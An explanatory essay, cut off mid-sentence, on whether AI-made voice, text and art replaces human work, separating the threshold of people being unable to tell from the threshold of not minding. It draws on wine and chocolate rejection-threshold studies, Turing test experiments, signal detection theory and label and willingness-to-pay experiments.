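# Indistinguishability and Indifference: Two Thresholds for AI Replacing Human Work in Voice, Text and Art

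## What are the two thresholds, and how can one be crossed without the other?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce speech, prose and pictures good enough to sell, and whether they replace the people who make these things depends on two thresholds. AI crosses the first, indistinguishability, when listeners, readers or viewers can't tell that a machine made an item. It crosses the second, indifference, when they don't mind knowing that a machine made it. The popular view that replacement will come once nobody can tell the difference treats the two thresholds as one. People can fail to detect a machine's work and still object strongly when they find out, or they can recognize it instantly and not care.

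Replacement here means that someone uses an AI-made item where they would otherwise have used a human-made one. For example, a dentist who paid an actor to record the "please hold" message last year might use a synthetic voice this year. The dentist makes that decision, so the actor loses the work whether the patients on hold dislike the new voice or never notice it. Audiobook listeners usually choose for themselves, so what they can hear and how they feel about it affect sales much more directly.

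Provenance is who or what made an item, whether or not the audience knows it. A jumper that somebody's grandmother knitted and one from a factory may look the same, but their provenance differs even with the labels cut out. Because provenance is a fact about an item's history, it can matter to someone who cannot perceive it.

An AI-made item is indistinguishable from human work when a stated group of judges, asked whether a human or an AI made it, does no better and no worse than guessing. Suppose a woman plays her family a string of voicemail greetings, half of them from a clone of her voice, and the family sorts them correctly about half the time. The clone is indistinguishable for that family, but a sound engineer might still pick it out, so the definition has to name its judges. It also has to include "no worse" because judges who are wrong nine times in ten must be hearing a real difference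 and mislabeling it. Researchers use a method called signal detection theory to separate skill from a habit of answering "AI". The criterion goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which.

Indifference holds when people who know an item is AI-made want it as much as the human-made equivalent at the same price. For example, a viewer is indifferent if they know that software translated a film's subtitles and would not bother to switch to a human translator's version that was also free.

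Another viewer would much rather have the translator's subtitles, but they cost extra or will not be ready until next month, so the viewer watches with the software's. This is acceptance, a weaker condition than indifference, in which people who know an item is AI-made still use it, perhaps only because it is cheaper, faster or easier to get. Usage figures alone cannot establish indifference, because both viewers watched the film with machine subtitles. A price cut on the AI version or a long wait for the human one can produce a great deal of acceptance among people who would switch back if the terms were equal.

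### Four combinations

There are four cases, depending on whether people can tell that an item was made by AI and whether they mind. Here, "minds" describes anyone who is not indifferent, whether they would grudgingly accept the item or refuse it.

| | Does not mind, once aware | Minds, once aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Can tell** | A driver hears at once that the satnav voice is synthetic and would not swap it for an actor's recording at the same price. | A householder recognises an automated sales call within a second and hangs up, though they would have heard out a human caller. |
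| **Cannot tell** | A commuter learns that software wrote the two-line weather summary on their phone and goes on reading it. | A widow treasures a condolence letter, learns that her friend had a chatbot write it, and throws it away. |

AI can cross either threshold without crossing the other. Drivers know a satnav's voice is artificial and don't mind, whereas someone who receives a condolence letter may mind learning that AI wrote it, even if they couldn't tell. Experiments have found both patterns. Most job applicants who were offered a choice between a human interviewer and an openly artificial one chose the artificial one, and readers who could not pick out AI poems rated poems lower when told that an AI wrote them.

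The condolence letter differs from the other three cases because the widow objects to AI writing it, but she behaves exactly like someone who does not mind unless she learns the source from a label, a confession or a leak. Listeners can tell at once that the satnav and the sales call use artificial voices. If a firm sells AI work that passes unnoticed, its customers' feelings about AI may not show up in its sales data for as long as the source stays hidden.

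### Blind preference

Blind preference is a third measure, separate from both thresholds. It is which item people like more when they aren't told where either came from. For example, a publisher might play listeners the same chapter read by a human narrator and by a synthetic voice, without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather keep listening to.

Two items can be indistinguishable, in the sense that people cannot tell which one AI made, without tying on blind preference. For example, one recording may sound slower and warmer than another, and listeners may clearly prefer one of them with no idea which came from a machine. They may well prefer the AI recording, precisely because they take its smoothness for a human professional's. Blind preference has no basis only when people cannot perceive any difference between the items.

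A blind preference also doesn't show what people will choose once the work is labelled. A listener may prefer the synthetic narrator in a blind test, then ask for the human one after learning which is which. Another may recognise the synthetic voice and still prefer it. So when a company reports that customers preferred its AI's work in a blind comparison, it has shown something about the work's quality but has not tested indifference.

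### Detection and rejection in wine and chocolate

The distinction between noticing something and minding it is older than the debate about AI. For an unwanted ingredient, food scientists measure both a detection threshold, the dose at which tasters notice it, and a consumer rejection threshold, the dose at which they start to prefer the sample without it.

Prescott, Norris and colleagues (2005) introduced the rejection threshold in *Estimating a "consumer rejection threshold" for cork taint in white wine* because they thought the wine industry was using the wrong limit. Cork taint is a musty smell caused by a compound called TCA, which usually gets into wine from the cork. Wineries commonly used trained panels to find the smallest amount of TCA a person could notice, and treated that amount as the limit for releasing a wine. But training makes people more sensitive to the taint, so a panel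 will flag bottles that ordinary drinkers would finish without complaint. The researchers expected that even ordinary drinkers would notice the taint at levels too low to put them off.

To check, they recruited 58 people in New Zealand who drank white wine at least once a week, and told them only that they would be comparing wines, without mentioning cork taint. Each taster was given pairs of glasses of a screw-capped Chardonnay, one plain and one with added TCA, and said which they preferred. The doses rose from zero to 32 parts per trillion. At least a week later the same people took triangle tests, in which two of three glasses hold the same wine and the taster has to find the odd one out, with doses up to 4 parts per trillion.

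By chance alone, half the tasters would prefer the clean wine and a third would find the odd glass. The researchers set each threshold at the dose where the group's result first rose above what chance could plausibly explain. For 58 people, that meant 45% finding the odd glass and 66% preferring the clean wine. The detection threshold was 2.1 parts per trillion and the rejection threshold was 3.1. Between those two doses, the group could pick out the tainted wine but did not reliably prefer the clean one.

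A gap of one part per trillion is small, and Prescott and colleagues gave no margin of error for either threshold. The rejection threshold also depends on the number of tasters, because a smaller group needs a larger majority for a statistically significant result. When the researchers repeated the preference test with 30 new tasters, the required majority rose to 70% and the threshold rose to 3.7 parts per trillion. They attributed the higher threshold partly to the stricter requirement. A very large group would probably have shown a significant preference at a lower dose, so falling short of the rejection threshold is weak evidence that people have no preference.

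Averaging over the individual tasters instead put detection at about 2.7 to 2.8 parts per trillion and rejection at 6.1 to 6.5. This widened the gap because a minority never rejected the tainted wine. In the repeat test, about one person in ten still did not reject it at 32 parts per trillion, more than eight times the group's threshold. Those drinkers either could not smell TCA or did not find it unpleasant. The data could not show which, because the triangle tests had stopped at 4 parts per trillion.

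The gap is wider in Riesling, where a compound called TDN can give the wine a smell of petrol. *Odour detection threshold and consumer rejection of 1,1,6‐trimethyl‐1,2‐dihydronaphthalene in 1‐year‐old Riesling wines* reports both thresholds for 36 untrained drinkers and two vintages. The drinkers noticed TDN at 20.6 micrograms per litre in the 2010 wine and 18.2 in the 2011, but began to prefer the clean wine only at 157 and 82.4, which are about 7.6 and 4.5 times the detection thresholds. Between the two thresholds, they could smell the compound but did not yet prefer the wine without it. The detection threshold was similar in both vintages while the rejection threshold nearly halved, which suggests that how much TDN people tolerate depends heavily on what else is in the wine.

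Chocolate shows more clearly than wine that two groups can perceive the same thing equally well but mind it to very different degrees. In *Rejection Thresholds in Chocolate Milk*, Harwood, Ziegler and Hayes (2012) added sucrose octaacetate, a bitter, food-safe substance, to chocolate milk and grouped tasters by whether they said they preferred milk or dark solid chocolate. Both groups detected the bitterness at practically the same dose, but in two separate experiments the dark-chocolate group's rejection threshold was about 2.3 times as high as the milk-chocolate group's.

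The same three researchers then tested solid chocolate with 43 people who preferred milk chocolate and 42 who preferred dark. The tasters tried pairs of dime-sized pieces, one plain and one bitter, with the bitterness rising from pair to pair. According to FoodNavigator's *IFT identifies bitterness thresholds for chocolate* (2012), the rejection threshold was 81.5 micromoles of the bitter substance per litre for all tasters combined and 113 for the dark-chocolate group. FoodNavigator describes the latter as twice the milk-chocolate group's threshold, while Penn State's *Bitter tastes quickly turn milk chocolate fans sour* puts it at more than 2.5 times, which would place the milk-chocolate group at 45 or below. The abstract of *Rejection Thresholds in Solid Chocolate-Flavored Compound Coating*, the paper behind both accounts, begins, "Classical detection thresholds do not predict liking".

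Milk and dark chocolate lovers did not differ in their tolerance, though, when the bitterness came from a different ingredient. In Harwood, Ziegler and Hayes's *Tolerance for High Flavanol Cocoa Powder in Semisweet Chocolate* (2013), 99 tasters compared ordinary semisweet chocolate with versions containing increasing amounts of naturally bitter and astringent cocoa from under-fermented beans. The group as a whole came to prefer the ordinary chocolate when this cocoa made up 80.7% of the cocoa powder. Tolerance for one source of bitterness was a poor guide to tolerance for another, so a person's tolerance for synthetic voices may not carry over to synthetic paintings.

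The word "rejection" also overstates what the test shows. In a forced choice the taster has to pick one of two, and as Harwood and colleagues point out, the taster may like the losing chocolate very much, only slightly less than the other. In *Exploring New and Modified Rejection-Type Thresholds Using Cricket Snack Crackers*, Ardoin, Romero and colleagues (2020) measured liking and preference separately. They replaced up to 20% of the whole-wheat flour in crackers with powdered crickets and had 150 people rate how much they liked each cracker, say whether it was acceptable, and then choose between it and a cricket-free one, with "no preference" allowed. Overall preference shifted to the cricket-free cracker at 10.6% cricket powder, but average liking was still above neutral as the share approached 20%.

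The tasters were no longer indifferent above 10.6%, but they still liked the crackers well above that level, so the thresholds for indifference and acceptance differ. A "no preference" option helps distinguish indifference from disagreement, because an even split in a forced choice could come from people who do not care or from two groups with strong, opposing preferences. In the cricket test, a quarter of the tasters declared a tie on texture at the lowest dose, while fewer than 3% declared a tie on overall preference at the highest. If an AI product wins exactly half of its comparisons with human work, people may likewise be indifferent or strongly divided.

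### Where the comparison with food fails

Read in reverse, the wine experiment resembles a technology getting better. As a heavy taint is gradually reduced, drinkers stop preferring the clean wine while they can still tell the two apart. If AI voices or pictures improved in a similar way, people who weren't told which version was human would stop favouring it before they lost the ability to tell the difference. Indistinguishability would then be a stricter standard than AI work needs to meet in the market, at least for work that people judge only by what they perceive.

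But the tasters in these experiments choose by taste alone, without knowing which glass holds the taint. The consumer rejection threshold therefore measures blind preference, not indifference as defined above, which concerns people who know. A group tasting blind can notice a taint without minding it, but a dose has to pass the detection threshold before it can change anyone's liking, which Ardoin and colleagues treat as a ground rule of the method. With AI work, people can object even when they perceive no difference. The widow with the condolence letter reacts to what she learns about it, although its words have not changed.

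Two details in the food studies come close to this. Prescott and colleagues quizzed their tasters afterwards and found that those who knew more about cork taint detected and rejected it at lower doses, but this general knowledge didn't tell them which glass was tainted. The cricket researchers warned people before the tasting, in case anyone had an allergy, that any of the samples might contain cricket. That warning applied equally to the cricket-free crackers, so it could not favour either side.

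The cork-taint series included one pair with no TCA in either glass. To reproduce the AI case, the researchers would have had to tell the taster that one of those two glasses came from a tainted bottle, then ask which one the taster preferred.

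## How do researchers measure whether people can tell?

The tasters in the cork-taint experiment had to find the odd glass among three. Researchers who study AI work more often show judges one item at a time, or a pair, and the format affects the judges' scores.

In the simplest task, a judge sees or hears a single item and says whether a human or an AI made it. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) had 300 listeners label clips this way. The task resembles ordinary life, where people usually come across a voicemail or a picture without a version known to be human to compare it with. However, the answers depend on how readily the judge suspects AI, as well as on what the judge perceives. A suspicious listener who answers "AI" to nearly everything will catch nearly every clone without hearing anything odd.

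A forced choice between two items removes that problem. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people a short story about deception, irony or a misunderstanding, followed by two correct answers to a question about it. A person had written one answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5 had written the other. Some participants had to pick the human answer and others the AI answer. Because one of the two always came from a machine, general suspicion of machines could not tilt the choice. Pairs are also easier to judge, because people can compare the AI item with a real human one instead of a vague idea of what humans produce.

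Other researchers ask people to rate realism. *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* defines realism as the extent to which people take an image for a genuine photograph or real food, and distinguishes it from image quality, attractiveness and familiarity. The AI pictures matched real ones on how healthy and how high in calories the food looked, but not on realism or on how willing people were to eat the food. Ratings can detect small differences that a yes-or-no answer hides, though a lower realism score doesn't show that anyone would call the item fake.

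### The conversational test

In Turing's game, an interrogator talks with a person and a machine and must pick which one is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment site for studies. The interrogator had up to five minutes with both partners on a split screen, and each partner tried to convince the interrogator that it was the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would win half.

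When instructed to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B won 56%. With a minimal prompt that only told them to convince the interrogator they were human, they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. The results therefore apply to a model together with its prompt, since a few paragraphs of instructions can determine whether the same model passes or fails.

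In a simpler version of the game, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. The AI's score should then be compared with how often interrogators judge real people to be human, not with 50%. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which interrogators judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 49.7% of the time and real people 66% of the time. The same paper describes a much larger test in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of those against a bot.

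Later three-way tests have had mixed results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Jones and Bergen then extended their own test to 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of games and LLaMA again won 56%, so time alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, at least up to 15 minutes. The prompt may explain more of it, since GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of the five-minute games, no better than ELIZA.

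Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finland, where they expected a model to struggle because it is trained on less Finnish and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt for playing a human, then had 36 judges question both it and another participant. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

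### Separating skill from habit

Raw accuracy mixes how well judges separate human from AI items with how ready they are to answer "human" in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of human-made items that judges call human, and F the share of AI-made items that they call human. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

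The formulas are based on a simple model in which each item gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of being human-made. The impressions from human items form one bell curve, those from AI items form another, and the judge answers "human" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means that the judge leans towards "human".

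The AI Art Turing Test, an online quiz from 2024 in which more than 11,000 people sorted 50 pictures, makes a good worked example. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, report that respondents called the human-made pictures human 63% of the time and the AI-made ones human 42% of the time. Since z(0.63) is 0.33 and z(0.42) is −0.20,

d′ = 0.33 − (−0.20) = 0.53

c = −(0.33 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ −0.07

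The two bell curves overlap heavily, with their peaks about half a standard deviation apart, and respondents had only a slight leaning towards "human".

If a more trusting group called 90% of human pictures and 77% of AI pictures human, its d′ would be 0.54, practically the same as that of the real respondents. But its accuracy on an even mix would be 56.5%, against about 60% for the real respondents, because it says "human" more often. The task also affects the percentage correct. For a forced choice between two items, d′ is √2 times the z of the share correct, so judges with a d′ of 0.53 should get about 65% of pairs right, although they get only 60% of single pictures right. Comparing percentages from the two kinds of study is therefore a bad way to decide whether AI has improved.

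A pooled d′ also combines all judges into one score, so a group of mediocre detectors can produce the same value as a few excellent ones among people who are guessing.

### When judges are reliably wrong

If judges call AI items human more often than they call human items human, d′ is negative. Researchers call this hyperrealism, and faces are the standard example. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes work by Miller and colleagues in which people judged AI faces to be real more often than real ones. The suggested reason is that AI faces look more average and familiar, and people take those qualities as signs of a real photograph. They can therefore separate the two sets of faces but label them the wrong way round. Someone who learned the right answers could use the same difference to sort the faces correctly.

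The effect doesn't hold for all AI faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people judged real faces to be real more often than AI ones. That experiment used a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, and faces from four racial groups, whereas Miller and colleagues had used only White faces. Either difference could explain the opposite result.

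GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is an example of hyperrealism in conversation, since interrogators picked the real person in only 27% of games. That gives a d′ of about −0.87, larger in size than the 0.53 for the AI pictures. By this measure, people separated GPT-4.5 from humans more sharply than they separated AI art from human art, but got the labels backwards. GPT-4.5 therefore failed by the definition of indistinguishability used here, although Jones and Bergen count the result as a pass. They respond to this objection by noting that real people differ in how human they seem, so one person would also beat another at this game. That is a fair reply if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person. But interrogators got no feedback between rounds, and with it some might have learned to distrust GPT-4.5's introverted, slang-using persona.

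A judge can separate AI answers from human ones and still label them wrongly, as GPT-4 did when Zhao and colleagues had it judge the same pairs of answers that people judged. Its d′ was 0.79 when it was asked to find the AI answer and −1.11 when it was asked to find the human one. (These figures aren't adjusted for pairs, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 0.53 above.) GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks. The longer answer was usually the AI's, so this habit helped GPT-4 find the AI answer but hurt its score when it was asked for the human one.

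Judges can score almost exactly 50% and still make consistent errors. In the Finnish test, they repeatedly took colloquial Finnish as proof that they were talking to a human. Of the 23 rounds in which they relied on it, they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. When judges asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of language models, they were right more often than wrong. The good and bad cues roughly cancelled out, which left the overall result at chance. If Finns stop treating colloquial language as a sign of a human, the same model could start failing the test.

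### How much evidence "no difference" needs

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Many studies use some version of this rule, which makes it easier for a model to pass when the sample is small. Suppose judges get 54% right. With 100 judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so the result does not differ significantly from 50%, but the judges' true accuracy could also be as high as 64%. With 10,000 judgments and the same 54% accuracy, the interval is 53% to 55%, which rules out guessing.

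In the Finnish test, the researchers scored each game +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an undecided one. The average was 0.03, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody were undecided, that interval would correspond to 35% to 68% correct answers. The test shows that the model was not easy to spot, but it can't show that judges were guessing.

Jones and Bergen recognise that their criterion "requires confirming a null result", and they used ELIZA to check that their interrogators could detect a machine at all. The interrogators could, but ELIZA is a crude program from the 1960s, and detecting it is weak evidence that the test could pick up a subtle difference. In the 15-minute version, LLaMA won 84 of 151 games. That gives an interval of about 48% to 64% for its win rate, which is consistent with both a tie and a clear tendency to mistake the machine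 for the person.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that people's accuracy differs from chance by at least a set margin, and the data must show otherwise. Researchers fix the margin before they collect the data, say five percentage points either side of 50%. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and one to rule out 45% or less. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. With the usual 5% level for each test, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

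Suppose judges are correct 54% of the time, and a study treats them as equivalent to guessing if the 90% interval lies within five points of 50%. With 100 judgments, the interval is about 46% to 62%, so the study doesn't establish equivalence. With 10,000, the interval is about 53% to 55%, so the study establishes equivalence even though the judges beat chance, because their advantage is smaller than the margin. With a two-point margin, the larger study wouldn't establish equivalence either. If judges really are guessing, a study needs about 860 independent judgments for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within five points, and more than 5,000 for two points. It needs more if many judgments come from the same few people or concern the same few items.

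The margin should depend on what the result is for. Five points is more generous than it sounds, because an audience averages 55% if nine people in ten are guessing and the tenth always knows. A company recording hold messages could accept that, but an audiobook publisher might not want a tenth of its customers to recognise every synthetic narrator, particularly if their reviews influence other buyers.

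In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their translation system had reached "human parity", a term used in machine translation and speech synthesis, on Chinese-to-English news. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' quality scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. Microsoft researchers defined human-level quality in nearly the same way for NaturalSpeech, a 2022 speech system, using listeners' scores for synthetic speech and for matching recordings. These are the best-known definitions in the two fields, and both make parity easier to reach with fewer judges, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

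Tests of parity in machine translation measure quality rather than detection, so parity is closer to a tie on blind preference than to indistinguishability. The result also depends on how much text the judges see, because a sentence can read well on its own and still clash with the one before it. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-examined the Microsoft translations in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) and found that professional translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences.

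### The judges, the items and the task

Every detection score depends on which items the researchers chose. The organiser of the AI Art Turing Test left out AI pictures with garbled text or malformed hands, so the d′ of 0.53 applies to good AI pictures, not to a generator's unselected first attempts. Zhao and colleagues likewise used only answers that got the story right, so that judges couldn't succeed by spotting a misunderstanding. These choices are sensible for testing AI at its best, but they make detection harder than it would be with typical output.

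Length also matters, because a longer item has more places where the AI can make a mistake. Barrington and colleagues used voice clips that averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged the longer ones more accurately. The wording of the question matters too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which paired GPT-5 answers with human ones, people had a d′ of 0.77 when asked to find the AI answer but only 0.27 when asked to find the human one, though the pairs were the same in both cases and finding one answer identifies the other.

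Anyone who takes a detection test knows that some items are fake and is trying to find them. Barrington and colleagues note that people pay less attention to voices in daily life and are probably easier to fool there. AI work can therefore go unnoticed in daily life even if judges in a test can pick it out.

Practice, by contrast, makes people better at telling, and the best evidence for this comes from writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by an AI given the same titles and subtitles. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged a little over half of the human ones, a d′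 of about 0.1. Five others regularly used language models for editing, copywriting or other writing work. On the same articles, they flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, a d′ above 3.

The researchers gave participants no training or feedback. The frequent users recognised words that the models of the time overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The other participants treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and mistakenly believed that humans write more grammatically than machines. They were wrong about half the time but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

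Over five batches, which included text from three AI models and attempts to disguise it, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. Individual users were less reliable. One caught 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those the researchers had asked the model to disguise, because she or he relied too much on informality as a sign of a human. The group was also very small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of one exceptional performer. The study shows that such readers exist, but not how common they are or whether they can still identify text from the models of late 2026.

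It is also unclear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who could identify the machine. The messages in their study were at most 300 characters long and came from a model playing a character, which leaves much less room for telltale habits than an article does. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers when asked to pick the AI answer, but no better when asked to pick the human one.

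Part of the reason seems to be that people's cues go out of date. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and most judges noticed. GPT-5's were not, but judges still treated length as a clue and made little use of the punctuation and typing errors that did separate the two. A simple statistical model using a dozen features, such as length, typos and punctuation, distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People scored far lower because they overlooked the differences. They might learn to spot them, so this result may not last as long as one where no difference exists.

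AI models already detect more of the difference between human and AI text than people do. GPT-5 was much better than people at picking out its own answers, with a d′ of about 2 however Zhao and colleagues posed the question. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 across 61 models between general capability and accuracy at telling human from AI documents. A reader who can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a letter can therefore ask a chatbot.

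## How do researchers measure whether people accept what they know is AI?

People who cannot detect AI work themselves may still learn about it from a label, a chatbot or a confession. To measure how much that knowledge matters, researchers have to change what people believe about an item while keeping the item the same.

### The label experiment

The standard method is to show participants one item, tell a random half that a human made it and the other half that an AI did, and ask everyone to rate it. The disclosure penalty is the average rating in the "human" group minus the average in the "AI" group. Because both groups see the same item and get their labels at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is caused by the labels.

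*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) measured acceptance with two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, with either a human author's name above it ("J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer"), Claude's name, or no author line. The 254 people in the analysis rated the story for creativity, originality, enjoyment and whether they would recommend it. The average was 4.72 out of 7 under the human name and 4.52 under Claude's, a penalty of 0.20. The spread of the ratings implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.64 for that penalty, so the AI label may have made no difference or may have lowered the rating by more than half a point. Larger experiments have found clearer penalties. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues) reports four experiments with 1,708 people in total, who liked the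 same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI.

Claude wrote everything that Todasco and Cesare's participants read, so the experiment did not compare AI fiction with human fiction. The size of the penalty for the AI label therefore doesn't show whether AI writes as well as people do. Even if the penalty were large, the AI's stories might be good enough to make up for it.

### Crossing true origin with the label

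A fuller design includes items of both origins and shows each under both labels. Suppose that readers rate two poems out of 10, one by a person and one by an AI, with these invented results:

| | Readers told a human wrote it | Readers told an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's poem** | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| **AI's poem** | 7.6 | 6.6 |

The AI label lowers either poem's score by 1.0, and the AI's poem scores 0.6 higher than the human's under either label. When both poems carry their true labels, the human's scores 7.0 and the AI's 6.6, because the penalty is larger than the AI's advantage in quality. An experiment that only relabelled the AI's poem would measure the penalty but not this advantage.

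Adding a group that sees no label helps show whether the AI label lowers ratings, the human label raises them, or both. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which 14 AI models acted as judges. They chose AI-written passages 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% when the passages carried a false human label. Human raters could react in the same two ways.

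Half of the labels in a fully crossed experiment are false, and participants may notice. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) crossed origin and label for pictures of faces while recording the brain activity of 30 people. They used AI faces that people in an earlier online study had reliably judged to be artificial, so the label "Made by a human" contradicted what viewers could see. Compared with unlabelled faces, falsely labelled faces produced a larger electrical response of a kind that researchers associate with re-evaluation. The design works best when people can't tell AI items from human ones, because then nothing in the items shows that a label is false.

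Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, avoided false labels by varying only whether buyers were told how the games were made. People designed small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others with no human input. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each game. Those who weren't told offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the people's games, while those who were told offered 6.0 cents more. Because the quality of the games was the same for both groups, the difference of 0.8 cents is the estimated human premium.

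That estimate is imprecise. A test of the difference gave p = 0.79, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 79% of the time if disclosure had no effect. This implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so the true premium could be zero or as much as about 7 cents, for games that buyers valued at around 40 cents. But the informed buyers clearly offered more for the AI's games, so any preference they had for human design was too small to outweigh the difference in quality. The human designers had also used an AI to write their code, so the experiment could not measure what buyers would pay for a game made without AI.

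### From ratings to repeat use

Participants give up nothing by rating a story poorly, and someone who calls an AI story soulless can still want to know how it ends. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that an AI label lowered people's ratings of a short story but not the amount they would pay to finish it.

Asking people whether they would buy something, or how much they would pay, comes closer to measuring what they would actually buy, but they don't have to follow through. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real payments for the same products. The hypothetical amounts were 21% higher on average, and the gap was wider for expensive products and specialty goods. If people overstate every price by 21%, a true premium of 3 for human work will look like about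 3.6. It could look larger still if people especially like to see themselves as supporting artists.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which three researchers published in 1964, makes people's answers cost them something. The game buyers went through it like this:

1. The buyer tries the game and the plain version that its designer started from, then states the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the game instead of the plain version.
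2. A spinner lands on a random price between $0 and $1.
3. If that price is below the buyer's stated maximum, the buyer pays the spinner's price and plays the game.
4. If it is higher, the buyer pays nothing and plays the plain version.

The buyer's best strategy is to answer honestly, because their answer only determines whether they buy and the spinner sets the price. Suppose the game is worth 40 cents to someone. If they say 25 and the spinner lands on 30, they miss a game they would have bought for 30 cents. If they say 60 and the spinner lands on 55, they pay 55 cents for something worth 40 to them.

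Participants don't always understand the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure. *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott, 2012) tested it on a card that people could exchange for $2 in cash. Some participants still gave other values, which Cason and Plott attributed to a misunderstanding of the rules. A likely mistake is to think that buyers pay the amount they name, as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, which makes it sensible to name less. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the errors. In a label experiment both groups will make such mistakes, so the difference between them is more reliable than the amounts themselves, but the extra noise can hide a small premium for human work.

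Careful instructions may help participants understand how to bid. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for subscriptions to AI assistants. The researchers explained why it was a mistake to bid too low or too high, then tested participants' understanding by asking what two imaginary bidders would pay. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), researchers told participants about the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules but never carried out the payments, and they acknowledge that the bids on their AI-written texts were hypothetical or only weakly incentivised. Readers should therefore check whether money changed hands, even when a study names the procedure.

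In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding honestly, for the same reason as with the spinner, and in theory the two methods produce the same answers. The auction's advantage is that other buyers set the price, as in a market. Researchers have used these auctions to sell AI and human pictures.

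A real choice between human and AI work is even stronger evidence, because the buyer has to give one of them up. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that total sales rose on a popular image platform after it began to admit AI images, but human creators lost out. Sales data like these reflect real spending, but prices and selection differ between human and AI images, and some buyers may not notice the origin of what they buy. A laboratory experiment can control for these problems, but it resembles real shopping less closely.

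Repeat use is the hardest test of acceptance. Someone may try an AI narrator out of curiosity and then go back to human ones, or complain for the first hour and then stop thinking about it. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers played each game for about a minute, too short a time to reveal either pattern.

### Indifference as a matter of price

Schmidt and Bijmolt define willingness to pay as the price at which a person is indifferent between buying a product and keeping the money. A similar calculation shows when someone will choose AI work over human work.

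Take an imaginary buyer who would pay 10 for a human-made print and 7 for an equally attractive one labelled as AI-made. This buyer has a human premium of 3. What they gain from a purchase is the print's value to them minus its price. If the human print costs *P*<sub>H</sub> and the AI print costs *P*<sub>A</sub>, they will choose the AI print when

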